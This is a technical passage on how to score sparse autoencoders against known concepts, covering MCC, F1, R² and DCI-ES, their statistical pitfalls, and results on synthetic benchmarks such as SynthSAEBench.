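Nonlinear recovery lowers the MCC even if no information is lost. If a concept z follows a standard Gaussian distribution and the feature is z³, we can calculate z exactly from the feature, but their correlation is only 0.77. Correlating ranks instead of values (Spearman correlation) gives 1 for any feature that rises or falls steadily with its concept, and so tests for the elementwise nonlinear class. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) instead matches features to concepts first, then trains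 a small neural network on half of the samples to undo the nonlinearity in each pair, and computes correlations on the other half. The matching still uses ordinary correlation, so a concept may already be paired with a worse feature if the best one is a strongly curved function of it.

*I Don't Need u* (2021) adapts the MCC to the affine class by fitting a linear map between the two sets of variables before computing correlations.

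The second form of the MCC compares directions instead of values, which is possible only if the true directions are known. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replace each correlation with the absolute cosine similarity between a column of the SAE's decoder and a true direction:

|w·d| / (‖w‖ ‖d‖)

They then use the Hungarian algorithm as before. This form requires no samples, but it ignores the encoder, and the examples from Cui and colleagues showed that an SAE with perfect directions can still produce wrong feature values. Taking the absolute value can also inflate the score. If concepts and features are never negative, a column that points exactly away from a concept cannot represent it but still counts as a perfect match.

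### Features as detectors

Many concepts in text are either present or absent, and we can treat a feature as a detector that fires whenever its value is above zero. Precision P is the share of its firings on which the concept is present. Recall R is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose that a concept is present in sentences 1 to 4 out of 8.

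| Feature | Fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| B | 3, 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| A or B | 1 to 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always on | 1 to 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | undefined |

If only one feature can be matched to the concept, both scores select C, even though A and B together describe the concept exactly and C does not. This is feature splitting, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes as a union of features with almost no overlap. A researcher who sees only the 0.89 would conclude that the SAE has a slightly inaccurate feature for the concept, and would miss the two features that each match half of it exactly.

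The last row shows that we can't interpret an F1 score without knowing how common the concept is. A feature that fires on everything has a recall of 1, and its precision is the concept's frequency p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.67 for a concept in half of all sentences and 0.02 for a concept in 1% of them. Feature A is never wrong when it fires, yet its F1 is no better than that of a feature that carries no information about the concept.

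Unlike correlation, F1 ignores how strongly a feature fires. A feature with values 1, 1, 1 and 5 on the first four sentences and 0 on the rest detects the concept perfectly, but its correlation with the concept is 0.63, so C would still score higher on the MCC. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the 5 means. If the fourth sentence gives much stronger evidence for the concept, the variation is informative, and a record that contains only "present" and "absent" cannot capture it.

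F1 can fall while the direction form of the MCC rises. In their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign each feature to the concept with the closest direction, compute the feature's F1 for that concept, and average over all features. When they made the strengths of the concepts more variable, the MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE. They explain that strong occurrences make a concept's direction easier to learn, while weak occurrences are hard to tell apart from the overlap between other concepts.

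Allowing several features per concept solves the problem of A and B. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses a many-to-one scheme as well as one it calls one-to-one, which picks the feature with the highest F1 for each concept. Some tests on trained networks use matching pursuit to build groups of features step by step. *Tree SAE* (2026) detects splitting with a rule from the earlier work on absorption, which checks whether a classifier's F1 rises by more than 0.03 when it can use another feature. Adding B to A raises F1 by 0.33. But a search that starts with C and adds one feature at a time stops before it finds the exact pair, because neither A nor B helps on its own.

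Groups of features also fit concepts too easily. If an SAE had a separate feature for each sentence, it could match any concept by combining the features of the sentences where that concept is present, but none of these features would fire on new sentences. A group therefore has to be scored on samples that weren't used to choose it.

### Predicting concepts from all features

R² avoids matching altogether. We fit a linear regression that predicts a concept z from all features at once, and compare the squared errors of the predictions ẑ with the concept's variation around its mean z̄:

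R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

In the example above, A + B predicts the concept exactly, so R² is 1. R² is also 1 whenever the features are an invertible affine mixture of the concepts, so it can test for the affine class but not for the stricter one. Li and colleagues therefore use the MCC when their theory guarantees recovery of individual variables, and R² when it guarantees recovery only as a group.

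Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, try to measure how much each feature contributes to predicting each concept, as well as how good the prediction is. They train a probe to predict each concept from all features and record the importance r_ij of feature i for concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1. For a linear probe, the importance can be the absolute weight. Four scores follow, plus a fifth called size, which is the number of concepts divided by the number of features.

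*Disentanglement* (D) is high if each feature matters for only one concept. For feature i, we divide its importances by their sum to get proportions p_ij and compute

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ p_ij log p_ij

with logarithms to the base d, the number of concepts. Dᵢ is 1 if feature i matters for a single concept and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average that gives important features more weight.

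*Completeness* (C) applies the same formula to each concept, so it is 1 if only one feature contributes to that concept and 0 if all features contribute equally. The logarithm's base is now the number of features, so the same split scores higher when there are more features. If A and B contribute equally and the only other feature, C, contributes nothing, completeness is 1 − log 2/log 3, or 0.37. In an SAE with 32,768 features, the same split gives 0.93, and an even split over ten features still gives 0.78. Completeness is therefore hard to compare between SAEs of different widths.

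*Informativeness* (I) is 1 minus the prediction error, so it resembles R² but allows nonlinear probes.

*Explicitness* (E) measures how simple a probe can be without predicting worse than more complex ones. We train probes of increasing capacity, plot their error against capacity and measure the area between this curve and its lowest point. E is 1 if the simplest probe is already as good as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value as capacity grows. E can be high even when all the probes predict badly. For pure noise, no probe does better than the simplest one, so E is 1.

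Together, the scores can separate the equivalence classes. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if there are as many features as concepts and D = C = I = 1 with a linear probe, the features recover the concepts up to order and sign. Scale doesn't matter because they standardize all variables. With a suitable nonlinear probe, the same scores imply recovery up to an elementwise nonlinear map. If only I and E are 1, and the simplest probe is linear, the features are an invertible linear mixture of the concepts.

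The scores were tested on about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven known variables, such as the colour of the object the arm is holding. The table shows results for two kinds of probe: small neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees).

| Representation | D, neural network | D, random forest | I, neural network | E, neural network | E, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
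| True values plus noise | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linear mixture of true values | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE (a variant meant to separate variables) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

In the first two rows, the scores behave as intended, with noise lowering informativeness and mixing lowering disentanglement. But explicitness depends on the probe. A linear mixture is easy for a neural network to undo and hard for decision trees, which split on one feature at a time. In the bottom row, with random forests as the probe, raw pixels score more than twice as high on disentanglement (D) as the β-VAE, even though individual pixels are not concepts. Completeness (C) was only 0.41 for the pixels, so reading the two scores together would have raised some suspicion.

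Larger representations also have an advantage. When Eastwood and colleagues enlarged an ordinary autoencoder from 5 to 500 dimensions, informativeness rose from 0.75 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.74 to 0.93, partly because even the simplest probe has more weights when it has more inputs. Wide SAEs should benefit in the same way. Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness in several kinds of SAE but relatively low completeness, which is consistent with each feature responding to one concept and each concept being spread over many features.

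### Correlated concepts

When a trained extractor scores badly, either the extractor or the score may be at fault. Joshi and colleagues test the scores without training an extractor. They generate concepts, compute features from them with a fixed formula, and check whether each score matches the result expected from that formula. With perfect features, the MCC and R² were close to 1 however the concepts depended on each other. The disentanglement score dipped when one concept was a function of another, because the probe could then use either feature to predict both.

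They propose four properties that a good score should have. First, it should not depend on how strongly the concepts correlate with each other, as long as the formula stays the same. The MCC violates this. Take two concepts with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and two features that mix them:

f₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂

f₂ = z₂ + 0.5z₁

The covariance of f₁ and z₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of f₁ is 1.25 + ρ. The correlation between them is therefore

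corr(f₁, z₁) = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

By symmetry, f₂ has the same correlation with z₂, so this correlation is also the MCC. The disentanglement score depends on the weights that undo the mixing. Since z₁ = (f₁ − 0.5f₂)/0.75, f₁ gets two thirds of the importance for z₁ and f₂ gets one third, whatever ρ is.

| Correlation of the concepts (ρ) | MCC | Disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
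| 0 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The features are equally mixed in every row, but the MCC rises from 0.89 to 0.98 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.8. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. Even when the concepts are independent, 0.89 seems too high for features that each contain the other concept at half strength.

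When two concepts nearly always occur together, a feature that mixes them is a good detector of either one, so a high MCC is defensible on that data. The same feature can be a worse detector on other data. For example, if positive film reviews in a corpus are mostly informal, a mixture of positivity and informality will track positivity well on that corpus and much less well on formal reviews. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by selecting the best feature for each concept on training sentences, where the concepts may correlate, and computing the MCC on separate test sentences, where they do not. This procedure would give 0.89 in every row of the example above. It requires test data in which the concepts vary independently, which is easy to arrange if a grammar generates the sentences but harder with ordinary text.

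Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated concepts. This removes the dependence on ρ, but R² can't answer the original question because it is 1 for any invertible mixture. They also criticize disentanglement (D) because it falls almost to zero under moderate mixing, as it does for a useless extractor. That criticism seems a little unfair, since Eastwood and colleagues designed D to be read together with informativeness (I). A D of 0.08 with an I of 1 means that the features contain all the information about the concepts but mix the concepts together, whereas a useless extractor would have an I close to 0.

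### Dropped concepts

The second property is that a score should fall when the features lose an independent concept, but not when they lose one that the remaining features determine. Joshi and colleagues started with ten concepts, kept perfect features for some of them and deleted the rest.

The MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one feature left, because it averages only over matched pairs. The usual formula for the direction form can also give a perfect score when concepts are missing, because it divides the total similarity by the number of features or the number of concepts, whichever is smaller. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this formula and recommend SAEs with 4,096 features for a synthetic model with 16,384 concepts, since they expect SAEs on language models to be too narrow as well. Such an SAE could score 1.0 with 12,288 concepts missing. They also report uniqueness, which is the number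 of different concepts among the features' closest matches, divided by the number of features. Uniqueness shows whether many features match the same concept, but not how many concepts are missing. Dividing by the number of concepts instead would show this, and the highest possible score would be 0.25.

R² did better. With independent concepts, it fell in proportion to the number kept, to about 0.1 when one of ten was left. When the deleted concept was the cube of a remaining one, R² correctly stayed near 1 with a nonlinear probe, though a linear probe explains only 60% of the variance in the cube of a Gaussian variable. But when the deleted concept depended on two others together, like the voltage in the resistor example, R² fell as though an independent concept were missing. The MCC stayed at 1.0 in both cases, so none of the scores distinguished this harmless loss from a real one.

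Joshi and colleagues report contradictory results for disentanglement. They prove that the score approaches 1 with unlimited data, because a concept that no feature can predict receives no importance and drops out of the weighted average. They also report a perfect score after nine of the ten concepts are lost, but elsewhere they describe a steady decline. A difference in normalization may be the cause. In the definition by Eastwood and colleagues, the importances for each concept add up to 1, even if the prediction fails. A single remaining feature then gets importance 1 for all ten concepts, so its disentanglement is 0. The same features can therefore score 0 or 1 depending on the normalization, which papers may not mention.

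### More features than concepts

The third property is that extra features should not change the score if they neither add nor remove information about the concepts. Joshi and colleagues tried several ways of adding such features, with up to ten features per concept. Copies of existing features caused no problems, but none of the scores passed all the tests.

The MCC was misleadingly low when several features represented the same concept. With two features per concept, the sine and cosine of its value, the MCC was about 0.85. With more than two, Joshi and colleagues divided the concept's range into intervals and gave each interval its own feature, so that exactly one feature per concept was active on each sample. At ten features per concept, the MCC was about 0.65, although the features still tracked the concepts. Feature splitting in SAEs is similar, so a falling MCC in wider SAEs may reflect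 finer splitting rather than worse features. Disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 in this test, since no feature mixed concepts.

The disentanglement score failed in the opposite case, where every feature was a linear mixture of all concepts. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten, so someone comparing the two scores would think that the larger representation had separated the concepts. The score probably rose because, among many random mixtures, a few are dominated by one concept, and the probe relies on those. R² dropped sharply when the extra features were nonlinear functions of several concepts.

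Ten features per concept is still few compared with the roughly 1,200 in the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which used an SAE with 32,768 features and 27 labelled concepts. Joshi and colleagues also leave out discrete concepts, which are the usual kind in text. Their constructed features show how a score can fail, but the errors may be much larger or smaller for an SAE on a language model.

### Noise and the number of samples

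The last and most basic property is that features unrelated to the concepts should score about 0. R² passed this test because it was computed on samples not used to fit the regression. The MCC failed it, since random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many features as samples.

The cause is selection. With n samples, the correlation between a concept and an unrelated feature is rarely exactly 0, and typically about 1/√n in size. The MCC picks the best of m features for each concept, so it reports something close to the largest of m chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate this noise floor as

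√(2 log m / n)

using the natural logarithm. The number of concepts does not appear in the formula, because each concept adds one more maximum of about the same size to the average.

From this they derive a rule of thumb that the MCC is unreliable once the number of features, m, exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. By that standard, practically every MCC for an SAE is unreliable. But their formula does not support the rule for large m, because it depends on m only through its logarithm.

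| Samples | 10 features | 16,384 features | 16 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The rule narrowly accepts ten features with 100 samples, where the floor is 0.21, and rejects 16,384 features with 10,000 samples, where it is 0.04. Joshi and colleagues list floors for ratios between 0.1 and 1 that all correspond to ten features, and in such small examples the ratio and the formula give similar warnings. Their simulated scores are higher than the formula predicts. They attribute this to the small samples, but that can't be the whole explanation. At a ratio of 0.5 they observed 0.83, while the exact distribution of chance correlations for ten features and 20 samples puts the best match for a concept at about 0.4.

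The formula is more useful than the rule if we solve it for the number of samples. To keep the floor below t, we need about 2 log m / t² samples. For 16,384 features, we need roughly 2,000 samples for a floor of 0.1 and 8,000 for a floor of 0.05. An SAE a thousand times wider would need less than twice as many samples.

However, a high correlation is uninformative when the sample is very small. Liu and colleagues' pronoun score of 0.989, for example, is based on eight words. With that few words, the best of 32,768 features made of independent Gaussian noise would have a correlation of about 0.98 with any target.

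SAE features are not Gaussian, which raises the noise floor further for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 5 of 1,000 sentences. A feature that fires only once, on one of those five, has a correlation of 0.45 with the concept. If 16,384 features each fire once, on a random sentence, about 82 of them will fire on one of the five. The noise floor is then at least 0.45, rather than the 0.14 in the table. For a rare concept, the noise floor depends more on the number of sentences that contain the concept than on the total number of sentences.

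Joshi and colleagues advise reporting a null baseline with every score, computed from a random or constant extractor with the same numbers of features, samples and concepts. For an SAE, Gaussian noise would be too easy a baseline, for the reason just given. A better one keeps the SAE's features, shuffles the concept labels across the sentences and repeats the matching. This breaks every real connection between features and concepts but preserves how often each feature fires and how common each concept is. A feature that always fires would still get an F1 of 0.67 after the shuffle, which would show that its original score isn't evidence of a real connection.

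Selecting features on one set of sentences and scoring them on another removes most of the score that chance alone would produce. A noise feature that happens to fit a concept on the training sentences is no more likely than any other noise feature to fit it on the test sentences. With the 1,007 sentences in Mueller and colleagues' test set, a chance correlation would typically be about 0.03 in either direction, and averaging over concepts would bring it closer to 0. They still include an SAE with random weights as a baseline, which guards against a different problem, since random combinations of informative activations can carry real information about a concept.

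More samples do not lower the floor for the direction form of the MCC. Its formula uses the number of dimensions, D, in place of n, because the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√D. For Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic model, which has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a floor of about 0.16. This is close to the model's average similarity between a concept's direction and its nearest neighbour, which is about 0.15.

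In small synthetic models, random directions can score very high. Song and colleagues compared two types of SAE on 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with 16 features each. The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard one 0.63. But matching 16 random directions to 16 others in 8 dimensions already gives an average similarity of about 0.6. The standard SAE had learned almost nothing about the true directions, although 0.63 looks like partial success.

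## Tests on synthetic activations with known concepts

Song and colleagues could compare an SAE's columns with the true directions because they had chosen those directions themselves. In such a test, the researcher picks a direction for each concept, draws the concepts' strengths at random, adds up the scaled directions and treats the sum as an activation. The extractor trains on these activations alone. The researcher then compares its columns with the true directions and its feature values with the true strengths.

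Tests on synthetic activations involve no text and no network, so a mismatch between the extracted and known concepts can have only two causes. Either the extractor made a mistake, or the overlap between directions destroyed information that no extractor could restore. A supervised probe trained on the same activations helps to distinguish these cases, because its success shows that the information is still there. However, as Shi and colleagues point out, the result holds only for the chosen method of generating activations. Applying it to a language model requires knowing how concepts are distributed in that model, which nobody does.

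### From toy models to recovery tests

This line of work began by asking how networks store concepts, rather than whether a method can recover them. Elhage and colleagues gave small networks five known concepts and two dimensions to store them in, then examined the directions the networks learned. When the concepts were dense, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

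Later that year, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether an SAE could recover known directions from artificial activations with twice as many concepts as dimensions. Some concepts were much more common than others, and their occurrences were correlated. An SAE with an L1 penalty learned directions close to the true ones. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too weak. Penalty strengths spanning almost a factor of ten worked, and SAEs with up to eight times as many learned directions as there were concepts still recovered nearly all the concepts. On a small language model, however, the indirect signs of good settings looked quite different from those on the toy data. In *Minor sparse coding update*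 (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge extended the toy test to 512 concepts, eight times the number of dimensions.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) separated learning directions from computing feature values. Their standard data had 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active at a time. In one experiment, they trained encoders on the true values, and a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than an SAE's encoder. In another, the methods had to learn both directions and values. Sparse coding, which solves a separate optimization problem for every input, beat the SAE by more than 10% on values and about 10% on directions. The gap was larger with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions.

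They also proved that this kind of gap is unavoidable. An SAE with 16 features first computes 16 numbers, all linear functions of the same 8 coordinates, so they can vary in only 8 independent ways. It then applies its activation function to each number separately. Such an encoder can't return the right values for every sparse combination of concepts, even where a slower search could. It may still do well on the combinations that are common in the data.

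O'Neill and colleagues say their experiments were limited because the concepts were uncorrelated and every input had the same number of active concepts. Absorption and hedging depend on correlations between concepts, so neither could occur in this data.

### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds correlation and hierarchy between concepts, and is much larger. The standard version has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and builds each activation as follows.

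1. Each concept has a target frequency, from 0.4 for the most common down to 0.0005 for the rarest. The generator draws a Gaussian number for each concept, and the concept fires if its number exceeds a threshold. For a frequency of 5%, the threshold is 1.64.
2. The Gaussian numbers are correlated, because each one is a weighted sum of 25 shared random factors plus noise of its own. With the standard settings, the shared factors supply about a quarter of each number's variance, and the numbers for two concepts typically have a correlation of about 0.05 in either direction.
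3. A concept that fires receives a random strength. The average is 5 for the most common concept and falls to 4 for the rarest.
4. Of the concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with four levels, where each concept above the lowest level has four children. A child's strength becomes zero if its parent is inactive. "Golden retriever", for instance, would require "dog", which would require "animal".
5. Children of the same parent exclude each other. If "dog" and "bird" both fire, the generator keeps one at random.
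6. A remaining child grows or shrinks with its parent. If "dog" has a strength of 6 and its average is 5, the strength of "golden retriever" rises by a fifth.
7. The activation is the sum of all directions, scaled by their concepts' strengths, plus a fixed offset. The directions are random unit vectors that an optimization procedure has pushed slightly apart.

Steps 4 and 5 would make children much too rare, so the generator raises their frequencies in advance. Suppose a parent has a frequency of 0.1 and each of its four children should have a frequency of 0.01. Each child must then fire in a tenth of the cases where the parent does. The generator multiplies this 0.1 by 1 + 3 × 0.1 to make up for losses to siblings, so it samples each child with a probability of 0.13. The resulting frequency is about 0.0107, which is close enough to the target of 0.01.

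On average, 34 concepts are active on each input. If we measure a concept's strength by taking the inner product with its direction, the other concepts add a random error of about 1, compared with a strength of 4 or 5 for the concept itself. This error matters because most concepts are rare. For a concept present in one of 200 inputs, a threshold at half its strength would produce more than two false alarms for each real occurrence.

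*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits other benchmarks using SAEs of the recommended width, 4,096 features, on the assumption that these SAEs learn mostly the 4,096 most common concepts.

### Results by architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million synthetic activations each. Their results include these averages over five runs. Variance explained measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, and is 1 if reconstruction is perfect.

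| Type of SAE | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka SAEs recover the concepts best, although they reconstruct the activations worse than all but the L1 version. The F1 scores of repeated runs differ by less than 0.01, so the random seed does not explain the overall order. The size of the lead over BatchTopK depends on L0. It is 0.15 at 25 active features but only 0.04 at 20. If each type uses the better of the two settings, the lead is 0.06.

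Logistic-regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common concepts, reached an average F1 of 0.974, far above any SAE. The comparison favours the probes slightly, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a separate threshold for each probe to maximize its F1, while an SAE feature counts as firing at any value above zero. Even so, the probes show that most of what the SAEs miss can be recovered from the activations with a linear map.

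Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead on recovery and matching pursuit on reconstruction when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the trees. However, in a model with highly variable strengths, the old L1 version had the best MCC, for reasons they could not explain. Stronger correlations raised the variance explained by most SAEs and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if features mix concepts that occur together.

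### Better reconstruction without recovery

Matching-pursuit SAEs have the lowest F1 in the table, which is surprising given O'Neill and colleagues' theorem. The theorem is about simple encoders and does not apply to matching-pursuit SAEs, which select their features one at a time.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of concepts fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between directions. More overlap lowered the variance explained by the other four types but raised it for matching pursuit, even though matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

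They attribute this to the overlap between columns. When 4,096 columns share a few hundred dimensions, one of them will usually fit the unexplained part of an activation quite well by chance. Adding that column improves the reconstruction even if its concept is absent. The narrow width may make this worse, since three quarters of the concepts have no column of their own and leave a remainder that only the wrong columns can fit.

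This is consistent with the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, which had as many features as concepts and no correlations. But it shows that a better search for a sparse reconstruction helps only if it finds the right one.

### How recovery depends on L0

In the standard benchmark, about 25 of the 4,096 most common concepts are active on an average input. Even an SAE whose features correspond exactly to those concepts must make errors if its L0 is higher or lower than this. With an L0 of 15, it can detect at most 15 of 25 occurrences, so recall, counted over all occurrences, is at most 60%. With an L0 of 45, at least 20 of its 45 firings must be wrong, so precision is at most 56%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision in every type of SAE.

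By this reasoning, 25 should be the best setting, yet BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had higher F1 scores at 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An absorbing feature represents two active concepts at once, so the SAE needs fewer active features than there are active concepts. An SAE that must use 25 also activates features whose concepts are absent.

A wrong L0 can also change the directions an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five perpendicular concepts in 20 dimensions. Each concept was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and the first was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the features for the other four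 concepts each took on part of the first concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, these features took on a negative part of it instead.

The cause resembles hedging. An SAE with too few active features has to leave out some active concepts, and leaving out a concept adds less error if the feature for its usual companion already contains part of it. In a larger model with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves that the correct solution is not a local minimum of the expected error when L0 is too low. Researchers who compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given L0 could therefore reject a perfect SAE in favour of one that mixes concepts.

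Setting L0 too high also mixed concepts but left many features correct, while setting it too low affected every feature and caused damage that was harder to undo. SAEs that began training with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the right directions, but SAEs that began at 2 and ended at 11 did not fully recover.

The true L0 is unknown for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns, which rises when columns contain parts of the same concepts. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a few SAE features worked best at around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

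The evidence that 200 is a correct L0 is weaker than the toy results. On one layer of Gemma, the average stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 and was lowest somewhere in that range, not at 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding an exact optimum. There may not be a single optimum, because at an L0 of 750 they saw signs that some features fired too often while others still fired too rarely.

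### Does failure here predict failure on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a best case for SAEs because the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in its data. They argue that an SAE that fails even under this condition is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

One objection is that they made failure inevitable by giving the SAE a quarter of the features it needed. They reply that SAEs on language models always have fewer features than there are true concepts, that this mismatch causes hedging there too, and that the problem is therefore to recover concepts cleanly despite it. This is a reasonable goal, but the four-to-one ratio is a guess, because nobody has counted the concepts in a language model and the count would depend on the level of description.

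We can estimate how much of the failure the width explains. Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, replaced the encoder with the true concept strengths and trained only a decoder with 4,096 columns, which reached an MCC of about 0.87. A Matryoshka SAE falls 0.21 short of a perfect MCC, and about 0.13 of that would remain even with perfect feature values. For directions, then, the objection is largely right, and an MCC of 1.0 is the wrong standard of comparison at this width.

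In the same post, however, Chanin describes changes to the encoder and training procedure that raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 without adding any features. A narrow SAE can evidently detect the concepts it has learned about as well as supervised probes can. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the right width doesn't guarantee recovery. On a different synthetic model, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts, even though width and L0 matched the true values.

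Another weakness of the best-case argument is that it works only if the benchmark is no harder than a language model in any respect that matters, not just linearity. Chanin writes in the later post that the synthetic model was intentionally difficult, and included hierarchy, correlation and overlap because they were known to cause problems. The average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate to be typical of a billion concepts in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. They also calculate that a model with 6,000 dimensions could hold ten trillion concepts with a similarity below 0.1. The benchmark is therefore harder than a large language model in its degree of overlap, which their experiments showed lowers recovery.

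On the other hand, the error in reading a concept also depends on how many other concepts are active. Relative to the concept's strength, the error is roughly √(L0/D), where L0 is the number of active concepts and D is the number of dimensions. This is 0.21 for the benchmark and would be 0.29 for Gemma-2-2b with 2,304 dimensions and an L0 of 200, so the benchmark would be easier.

The benchmark reproduces several patterns known from language models, which is the better evidence that its results transfer. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of feature quality despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are nearly equal, and probes beat SAEs. This agreement supports using the benchmark to rank existing types of SAE, but it is weaker support for the claim that an SAE with an F1 of 0.88 on the benchmark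 must do badly on a language model.

### Is the architecture the bottleneck?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs fail even when all concepts are linear directions, and conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE architectures and training, "not in the representation hypothesis". They are responding to the common defence that SAEs fail on language models because the models' concepts may not be linear.

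This is well supported for the benchmark itself. The probes had already shown that the activations contain the missing information, and Chanin's later experiments showed that a different SAE can extract it. Chanin had the language model Claude work on the benchmark in a loop, proposing a change, testing it and writing a report each time. One successful change was a small addition to the encoder. After making a first guess at the features, the encoder computes what this guess fails to reconstruct, encodes the remainder, adds 30% of the result to the first guess and selects the active features again. Another successful change was to start training with a higher L0 and reduce it gradually, which fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that SAEs recover from an L0 that starts too high.

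More than three such corrections made recovery worse and reconstruction better, as with matching pursuit. A reader of the post reported a higher F1 of 0.989 after switching off every feature whose removal would not harm the reconstruction. This is above the probes' 0.974, which is possible because a linear probe detects each concept separately, while this method takes the other active features into account.

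Directions improved less, with MCC rising from 0.78 to 0.84 against the ceiling of about 0.87. Chanin doubts that an SAE of this width can exceed the ceiling without a new kind of reconstruction loss. The remaining problem therefore lies in the loss and the width rather than the encoder. The features of these SAEs fire at almost exactly the right times, but the corresponding columns still contain parts of other concepts.

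The conclusion does not follow for language models, because a benchmark in which every concept is linear by construction cannot show whether a language model's concepts are linear. It does show that SAEs can fail even when concepts are linear, so their failures are not good evidence against the linearity hypothesis. Nonlinear concepts and this kind of SAE failure may still occur in the same model. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which would remain a problem for an extractor that assigns one direction to each concept, however good its encoder.

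Chanin has not been able to show that large gains on the benchmark carry over to language models, as they should if the SAE architecture were the only bottleneck. The 30% correction appeared to break SAEs on language models, and smaller corrections had no effect distinguishable from noise. Chanin also suspects that some of the benchmark improvement came from tuning to one synthetic model, since every attempt was scored on it.

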